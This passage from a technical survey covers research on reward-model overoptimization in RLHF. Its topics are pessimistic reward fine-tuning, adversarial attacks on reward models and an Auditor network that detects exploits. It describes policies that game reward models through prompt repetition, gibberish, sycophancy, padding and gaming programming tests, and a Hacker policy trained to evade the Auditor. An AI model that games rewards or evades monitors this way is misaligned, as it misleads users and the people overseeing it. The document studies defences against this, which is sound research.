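To see how w affects the scores, suppose people prefer a good summary to the reference summary 73% of the time, and the data contain no comparisons with a third summary that exploits the reward model. An ordinary reward model would give the reference summary 0 and the good one 1, and might extrapolate a score of 3 for the exploit.

PET can lower the exploit's score without worsening the fit, whatever the value of w. Once the exploit scores below the good summary, best-of-n usually selects the good one, and PET starts lowering its score too, which does worsen the fit. If best-of-n always selects the good summary, the total is lowest when the model's predicted preference for it is 1/w below the actual rate. At w = 10, the model predicts 63% instead of 73%, and the good summary's lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.54. If w is below about 4.3, the two summaries get the same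 score, and a policy can no longer learn which is better.

An ordinary reward model already fits its data as well as it can, so a small change to its scores barely worsens the fit but immediately lowers the relative score of its best responses. Frankel and Kartik's designer gains from underweighting her data for a similar reason.

When w is too large, PET changes almost nothing. If a few comparisons favour the exploit by chance, fitting them keeps the exploit's score high, just as A does better than B on the objective once w exceeds 90. In the experiments, the fine-tuned reward model's loss was as low as the ordinary model's, so a reward model could evidently be much more pessimistic and still fit the data as well.

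PET is much less able to correct errors that the comparisons support. If raters consistently prefer padded summaries, lowering the score for padding raises the loss. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, a later version of the paper, reports that the ordinary reward model was biased towards long responses and that PET removed most of this bias. Much of the bias may have come from extrapolation rather than the raters' choices.

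### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for pessimism is older than PET. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In one constructed case with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. With a pessimistic method, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

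Zhu and colleagues' method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across all sets of weights reasonably consistent with the data. AdvPO later used almost the same formula, but Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty using the differences between compared responses, not the responses themselves. If the data compare only two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the comparisons provide information about the second weight but none about the first, which affects both scores equally. Each score is therefore uncertain, although the gap between them may be well known. Subtracting a reference response's score removes this irrelevant uncertainty, which is another reason to use relative scores.

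*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to more general reward models. In its version, the policy moves first, and an adversary then picks the reward model that minimizes a weighted sum of the policy's relative score and the loss on the data. Adding a KL penalty allows the problem to be replaced with a simple method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), which trains the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO) and adds a term that rewards imitating the preferred responses in the data.

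The paper illustrates the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beats b. DPO lowers the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability between a and c, so the policy might give c, the worst response, half the time. Adding the imitation term raises the probability of a to 100%.

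Xu and colleagues adapt this analysis to PET. They compare the true reward of the best-of-n policy that uses PET's reward model with that of any other best-of-n policy with the same n and base policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, PET's policy falls short by no more than

(1 + exp(R))² × (C² + 1) × √(6 log(K/δ)) / (4√N).

Here all scores lie between −R and R, K measures how many meaningfully different reward models the developer's class contains, and C is the coverage coefficient. The class must include the true reward, and w must grow in proportion to √N, so the method becomes less pessimistic as data accumulate.

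C measures how wrong a reward model could be about the other policy's responses, relative to its typical error on the comparisons in the data. In the example with three summaries, the data cover a policy that chooses the good summary but not one that chooses the exploit, because a reward model could fit every comparison perfectly and still be wrong about the exploit. For the exploit policy, C is therefore infinite and the guarantee is empty. PET's policy should do about as well as the best policy that the data cover, but it could miss a better one that they don't cover.

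The bound is loose. With R = 1, C = 2 and log(K/δ) = 50, which would mean a very simple class of reward models, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about nine million comparisons. It applies only to best-of-n policies, not to policies trained with PPO. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that another pessimistic correction improves on ordinary best-of-n sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified model of language and rewards.

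The proof also has a gap. It requires the total for PET's reward model to be no higher than the total for the true reward when both are computed with the same policy, the best-of-n policy for PET's model. Solving the minimax problem guarantees this only when each total is computed with that reward's own best-of-n policy. Liu and colleagues handle the corresponding step by assuming a sufficiently regular class of reward models and using the KL penalty, which gives each reward a single best policy. Without the penalty, the step can fail if several responses tie for the highest score, and lowering the highest scores tends to create ties.

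### Results with best-of-n sampling

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia-1b for every policy and reward model. A much larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries won 25.6% of these comparisons.

The next table shows the win rates for best-of-n sampling, with the same n for fine-tuning the reward model and for selecting the summaries:

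| n | Ordinary reward model | After PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET improved the win rate by about six points on average, and by 7.2 points at n = 64, the setting used in the other experiments. Shrinking all the scores equally wouldn't change which response best-of-n sampling picks, so PET must have improved the ranking.

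These results don't show that PET prevents overoptimization, because the ordinary reward model's win rate was still rising at n = 128 and might have declined with more samples. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in some cases the loss from best-of-n sampling grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error, until it levels off. That paper proposes a pessimistic method that uses 8,192 samples per prompt. Xu and colleagues could use only 64, and they left the method out of their comparison because it did poorly with so few.

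### Results with PPO

PPO provides a much harder test. The researchers trained policies on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty, and used a coefficient of 0.05 for the penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against people | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| After PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

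Without a penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model became much worse than before training. The policy trained on PET's reward model also moved very far from its starting point, but its summaries were as good as those from ordinary training with a penalty.

PET trains the reward model to give lower scores to responses selected from 64 samples, and that selection moves the distribution by at most 3.2 nats. The pessimism somehow carried over to a policy 114 nats away, well beyond what the theorem covers.

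Xu and colleagues also compared this policy, trained with PPO on PET's reward and no penalty, with several alternatives. One of them, χPO from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. χPO therefore penalizes making a response 100 times as likely far more than the KL penalty alone would.

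The second task was to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that supplied the training preferences also scored the policy's continuations, so the true reward was known. To make the task harder, the researchers used about a quarter as much data as Rafailov and colleagues had.

| Method | Summaries: win rate against people | Summaries: PET policy's win rate against it | Reviews: positive sentiment |
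|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 72.0% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-n, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 61.6% | 90.7% |
| PPO with KL penalty, ordinary reward | 40.2% | 57.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| RPO | 34.0% | 58.4% | 93.5% |
| χPO | 39.2% | 52.8% | 92.8% |
| PPO without KL penalty, PET reward | 40.8% | – | 98.3% |

The PET policy clearly beat PPO with a KL penalty in direct comparisons of their summaries, although the two had nearly the same win rate against human-written summaries. The PET policy only tied with DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

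PET's lead over DPO on film reviews is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a second random seed, PET averaged 96.1% across the two runs with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the second run must have scored about 93.9%, below DPO's 95.0%. DPO's score hardly changed between seeds.

### Does PET make the KL penalty unnecessary?

The later version of the paper has the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary". The summarization results support this for one small model, and repeating the training with a different random seed gave a similar win rate. The results also show that a large KL divergence doesn't always mean a policy has gone wrong.

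Xu and colleagues also argue that the penalty is harmful because it rules out good policies far from the reference. In their experiment, adding it to PET's reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, but they tried only one coefficient. A penalty a fifth as large was enough for Coste and colleagues' ensembles, and a weak penalty might also work better with PET than no penalty.

Their theoretical argument is that dropping the penalty gives a tighter guarantee, because Liu and colleagues' bound has an extra term equal to the compared policy's KL divergence divided by √N. But a smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't mean the actual loss is smaller. The extra term is also small. With 64,832 comparisons and a policy 10 nats from the reference, it is about 0.04, while the rest of the bound is about 1.2 with the values used above.

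Other theoretical work treats the penalty as a useful form of pessimism. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis justifies keeping the policy close to the original one, since that keeps it among responses the data cover. χPO goes in the opposite direction from PET by using a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large moves more heavily. Hahami and colleagues use both the penalty and a pessimistic reward. They note that the two play distinct roles, although they tie the coefficients together for simplicity.

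Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, which PET doesn't try to prevent. A pessimistic reward doesn't encourage varied answers, and without a penalty the best policy repeats whichever response scores highest. Xu and colleagues didn't measure diversity. The film-review test wouldn't detect a loss of fluency either, because it scores only sentiment and a policy could do well by repeating praise.

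PET also assumes fixed preference data. When developers collect new comparisons after each round, the policy's responses help determine the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) therefore reverse the order of the game and make the policy the leader. They show that if the policy's training doesn't account for its effect on later reward models, the policy can exploit a reward model's error and retraining can reinforce the exploitation. They add a correction for this effect to the policy's objective and keep the KL penalty.

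## Training reward models on adversarial responses

PET, the pessimistic fine-tuning method, lowers the scores of the responses a reward model scores highest, without checking whether they are good or bad. A developer who could tell which ones were bad could label them as bad and retrain the reward model on those labels, which is called adversarial training. High-scoring responses are easy to find, because any policy trained on the reward will produce them, but it is harder to identify the bad ones without paying people to read them all.

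### Searching with two reward models

Bukharin and colleagues found in their tests that disagreement between reward models predicted quality only for adversarial responses. Their method, Adv-RM, therefore uses disagreement with a second reward model to find training examples rather than as a penalty.

Call the reward model under attack the target and the other one the checker, and put both on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adv-RM trains a language model, the adversary, to maximize the average of

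target(y) − λ × checker(y), subject to target(y) > T,

where T is the target's average score for the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. A response that misses the threshold earns the target's score minus a large constant. This is always worse than passing, but the adversary still gains by moving towards the threshold.

The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. Here is why they don't simply maximize disagreement, with λ = 10:

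| Response | Target | Checker | Disagreement | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the target likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

The models disagree equally about the two responses, but only the second is likely to be bad.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train the adversary with reinforcement learning, and collect the responses it produces along the way.
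2. Keep a response only if it passes the threshold and its value of target − λ × checker has a z-score above 1.96. This means that it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the initial policy's responses. If those values are normally distributed, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses would qualify.
3. Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
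4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model in the same way.

The researchers stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. The new pairs needed no human labeling, but their labels are only as accurate as the checker's low scores.

### Mistakes in public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a synthetic setting, where a gold model labelled the reward models' training data. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the adversarial response higher than the other response and the gold model scored it lower. A stricter test required the target to score the adversarial response above average and the gold model to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

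Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 held-out prompts by both the ordinary and the strict test. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 18.8% of prompts by the ordinary test and on none by the strict one. The researchers also trained a policy on the target for three times as long as was best for quality. Its responses succeeded as attacks on only 7.6% of prompts by the ordinary test and 1.3% by the strict one, because many were still good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

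The threshold and the large λ were both essential. Adv-RM's strict success rate on the training prompts was 92.9%. It fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

The researchers then attacked three large public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better response. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set:

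| Target | A flaw it rewarded | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | No punctuation | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that TextFooler and an overoptimized policy each succeeded at most 24% of the time against any of the three reward models. The low figure from Llama 405B's judgments may mean that adversarial responses can mislead language-model judges too. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so a developer can't just reuse a list of another reward model's mistakes.

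### Training policies on the corrected reward model

The team trained policies on the new reward models to see whether the extra pairs helped. In the synthetic setting, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative: a single reward model, the mean of an ensemble, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and RRM, which adds pairs that use responses to other prompts. Gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with a single ordinary model. The main difference was that it declined much less after the peak.

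In a second experiment, the reward models were trained on human preferences, and other models evaluated the policies. With Adv-RM, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM also performed well, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM. A developer who can stop ordinary training at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM except much more room for error.

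This difference hardly shows in overall RewardBench accuracy, which rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. Scores rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat questions and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell slightly on ordinary chat and safety.

Adv-RM takes 672 hours of computation on A100 graphics processors, three times the 224 hours needed for ordinary training. Ordinary training takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model.

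Policies did best when the reward model trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and got worse when the researchers added more. The researchers suggest that the adversary's responses are too similar to one another, so a reward model that trains on many of them overfits.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM, short for "robust reward model" (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), finds bad responses without an adversary or a second reward model. The paper starts from the observation that both responses in a preference pair usually address the prompt. A reward model can therefore do well without using the prompt much. For example, if the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can get 80% of them right just by counting words.

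RRM addresses this by adding training pairs that include responses written for other prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg and another asks for a history of Rome. For the egg prompt, RRM adds a pair in which a short answer about eggs is preferred to the long essay on Rome. It also adds pairs in which neither response is about eggs and labels them as ties, however much the responses differ in length or formatting. A reward model that scores responses only by length will get many of these pairs wrong.

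For each original pair, the method takes four responses from two other prompts. It labels both original responses as better than each of these four, which gives eight new pairs, and labels the six pairs among the four as ties. Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model anything, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted preference differed from the label by at least 20 percentage points. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

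They trained both reward models from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and used them to improve the same language model's answers. The next table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and the average number of characters per answer:

| Policy | Ordinary reward: win rate | RRM: win rate | Ordinary reward: length | RRM: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% | 3,072 | 1,770 |
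| Best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| Direct preference optimization | 33.5% | 52.5% | 2,416 | 1,723 |

Much of the advantage comes from the adjustment for length. Without it, the win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0% for best-of-64 sampling and from 41.1% to 43.3% for direct preference optimization. Still, the RRM policies won more often with much shorter answers. The ties added little, since leaving them out lowered the last adjusted win rate in the table only to 51.7%.

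On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming depend less on superficial features and that developers can check answers in these areas in other ways.

Borrowed responses only help with features unrelated to the prompt. An answer that flatters the user's stated opinion is on topic, so borrowed responses do little to discourage it. Borrowed responses are also easy to recognize as bad. When Bukharin and colleagues used them as attacks, none succeeded. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, where good answers tended to contain the word "AI", RRM slowed the spread of the word but also held back quality.

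### Edited versions of rejected responses

A developer can also take a response that people rejected and change it in ways that shouldn't make it better. If the edited version outscores the response people preferred, the reward model has made a mistake. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies this idea to reward models and to two kinds of search-engine model, which score how relevant a text is to a query.

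Three attacks edited rejected responses: one made simple changes such as swapping letters or repeating words, one replaced tokens using the model's gradients (HotFlip), and one replaced words with others that were likely in context according to a language model. Each kept the 16 highest-scoring versions of a text, tried 16 edits of each and repeated this up to 512 times. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if the score went up.

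To make the reward model more robust, they penalized it whenever an edited text outscored the original. They also trained it to withstand small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each token. This is how a 3-billion-parameter reward model did before and after training with the combined method:

| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training | Average number of edits, ordinary and combined |
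|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 and 276 |
| HotFlip | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 and 272 |
| Plausible replacements | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 and 83 |
| Unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | – |

The averages count a failed attack as 512 edits. Combined training made attacks harder but left most of them possible. Training against a single attack gave less consistent protection. For example, HotFlip training cut the success rate of HotFlip attacks to 68.3%, but lowered the success rate of inserted sentences only to 2.04%. Larger reward models were not reliably more robust. Among three Skywork models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

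Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies on ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash compared the answers. The table shows how often the policies with adversarially trained rewards won and lost against those with the ordinary reward:

| KL coefficient | Medium-strength adversarial training, won–lost | High-strength, won–lost |
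|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3%–42.6% | 46.5%–42.5% |
| 0.02 | 46.1%–39.9% | 45.8%–38.9% |

The differences were small but statistically significant, and the better policies also stayed closer to their starting point. The high-strength reward model predicted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one but produced a better policy. As with Adv-RM, a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons poorly predicted how reliable it would remain under optimization.

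This was a mild test of overoptimization, because the ordinary reward never failed badly. At a coefficient of 0.01, the policy trained on the ordinary reward still beat the original language model by 55.5% to 39.2%. The experiment shows that adversarial training can produce somewhat better policies, but not how much longer training can continue before quality falls.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

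Adv-RM, RRM and the edited responses all change the reward model through its training data. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a small network, the Auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting it. The Auditor takes the reward model's activations just before the final layer as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good.

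It learns by playing against a policy called the Hacker, which PPO trains to maximize

reward + 0.5 × log(Auditor's probability) − 0.1 × KL divergence from the initial policy.

The Hacker therefore looks for high-scoring responses that the Auditor misclassifies as good. The Auditor trains on the Hacker's latest responses and on earlier ones that it failed to detect, so it doesn't forget old exploits.

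Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good, so the method has to choose which ones to treat as exploits. It gives each response a suspicion score of (1 − C) × G. G is how far the response outscores the one people preferred, as a multiple of the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine similarity, in activation space, between the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's.

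For example, suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does, C might be 0.9 and the suspicion score 0.2. If it differs in a different way, C might be 0.2 and the suspicion score 1.6.

Once the game is over, the Auditor's parameters stay fixed and a new policy trains on

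reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ,

with γ = 2 or 3. The researchers compared 500 good responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor gave them average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a good response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, separated the two groups less clearly, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

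Multiplying only makes sense if the rewards are positive, because it would raise an exploit's score of −2 to about −0.09. Scores learned from preference pairs have no natural zero, so a developer would first have to choose a suitable scale.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking: abandoning correct answers when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing overly long answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

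| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Gamed programming tasks | Held-out programming tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
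| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM beat the ensemble on every measure, but the Auditor did much better than either. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses (the row above the Auditor's) reduced sycophancy by 4.5 points compared with Adv-RM, and using the Auditor instead reduced it by another 6.7. For gamed programming tasks, the reductions were 4.1 and 13.9 points. Most of the improvement over Adv-RM therefore came from the Auditor rather than from better training examples.

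Beigi and colleagues chose the Auditor's size and the value of γ separately for each task, which helped its results. The Auditor was also less reliable on kinds of exploits it hadn't trained on. On the kind it had trained on, it ranked a random good response above a random exploit 79% to 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 75% to 77% for an Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on long answers, or the reverse. It fell to between 55% and 62% for an Auditor trained on programming and tested on either of the other two tasks, or the reverse.

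Exploits themselves carried over more easily. Training a Hacker only to cheat on programming tasks also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without further training. It compares the model's activations on good responses and matched exploits, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the final layer's weights. Across eight reward models, this made the scores more robust than fine-tuning did and preserved general accuracy. However, the developer must already have examples of the exploits.

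### Observing the follower instead of pricing its moves

Jury needs to know how much money or effort each change takes before she can set her threshold. A developer who doesn't know which responses her reward model overrates can instead train a policy on a draft of the reward and look at the responses it produces. Similarly, the school could let some families game a trial version of its admission rule, see that they bought more books, and then revise the rule.

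Levanon and Rosenfeld's method for strategic classification has a similar loop, but it calculates people's responses from assumed costs, and each person keeps their original label. Edited responses are the closest match, since a rejected answer with a few swapped letters is still a bad answer. The adversary in Adv-RM writes new responses, which have no original label, so the developer needs the checker to label them.

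Sampling also gives up the guarantee that a cost function provides. If nobody can gain more than 2 points, raising the threshold by 2 counters every way of gaining them, including ways Jury hasn't anticipated. Adversarial training counters the exploits that the search found and possibly similar ones.

The search also doesn't always imitate the policy that the developer is worried about. The adversary in Adv-RM has no KL penalty, unlike a policy in ordinary training, and its main objective is to get a low score from the checker. This may be why it produces gibberish, while an overoptimized policy mostly produces heavy formatting. PET uses the exact best response under best-of-n sampling, so it is closer to a true strategy-aware rule in this respect. The Hacker also resembles a real policy more closely than Adv-RM's adversary does, except that it tries to evade the Auditor.

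### What the search can miss

If the target and the checker both overrate a response, Adv-RM won't find it. With λ = 10, a bad response that both models score at 2 gives the adversary a reward of −18, so it learns to avoid the errors that the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and programming to it.

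The checker can also mistake a good response for a bad one. Adv-RM would then label that response as rejected and train the new reward model to repeat the mistake. People confirmed about four-fifths of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) find adversarial responses without a checker in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. They train one policy on the preference data and a second on the same data with the labels reversed, so that the second tends to write bad responses. As the second policy writes, they steer it towards words that the reward model scores highly, which yields bad responses with high scores. They steer the first policy the opposite way to find good responses with low scores. Retraining on both kinds of response made the reward model more robust, on average, than ordinary training or RRM when they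 added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings.

But these labels come from the original preferences. If raters consistently favoured padded answers, the policy trained on their choices would pad its answers, and the method would count those padded answers as good. The Auditor has the same weakness, because padding would then lie in the direction from rejected to preferred responses. Beigi and colleagues note that problems in the preference data may need a different remedy.

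A search can also fail because it isn't thorough enough. Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller search budget exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training, since many attacks that fail within 128 steps succeed within 512. Adv-RM's attack may have stopped working after two rounds only because this particular adversary couldn't find the weaknesses that remained.

The policy that trains on the finished reward model may be better than the adversary at finding responses that exploit it. In the Adv-RM experiments, both the adversary and the later policy started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the reward model wasn't tested against a more capable policy. In the Auditor experiments, the later policy had a KL coefficient of 0.05, half the Hacker's, which left it freer to move away from its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes how a similar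 problem can arise for models that check each step of a solution. As the problem-solving model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes becomes less able to catch them.
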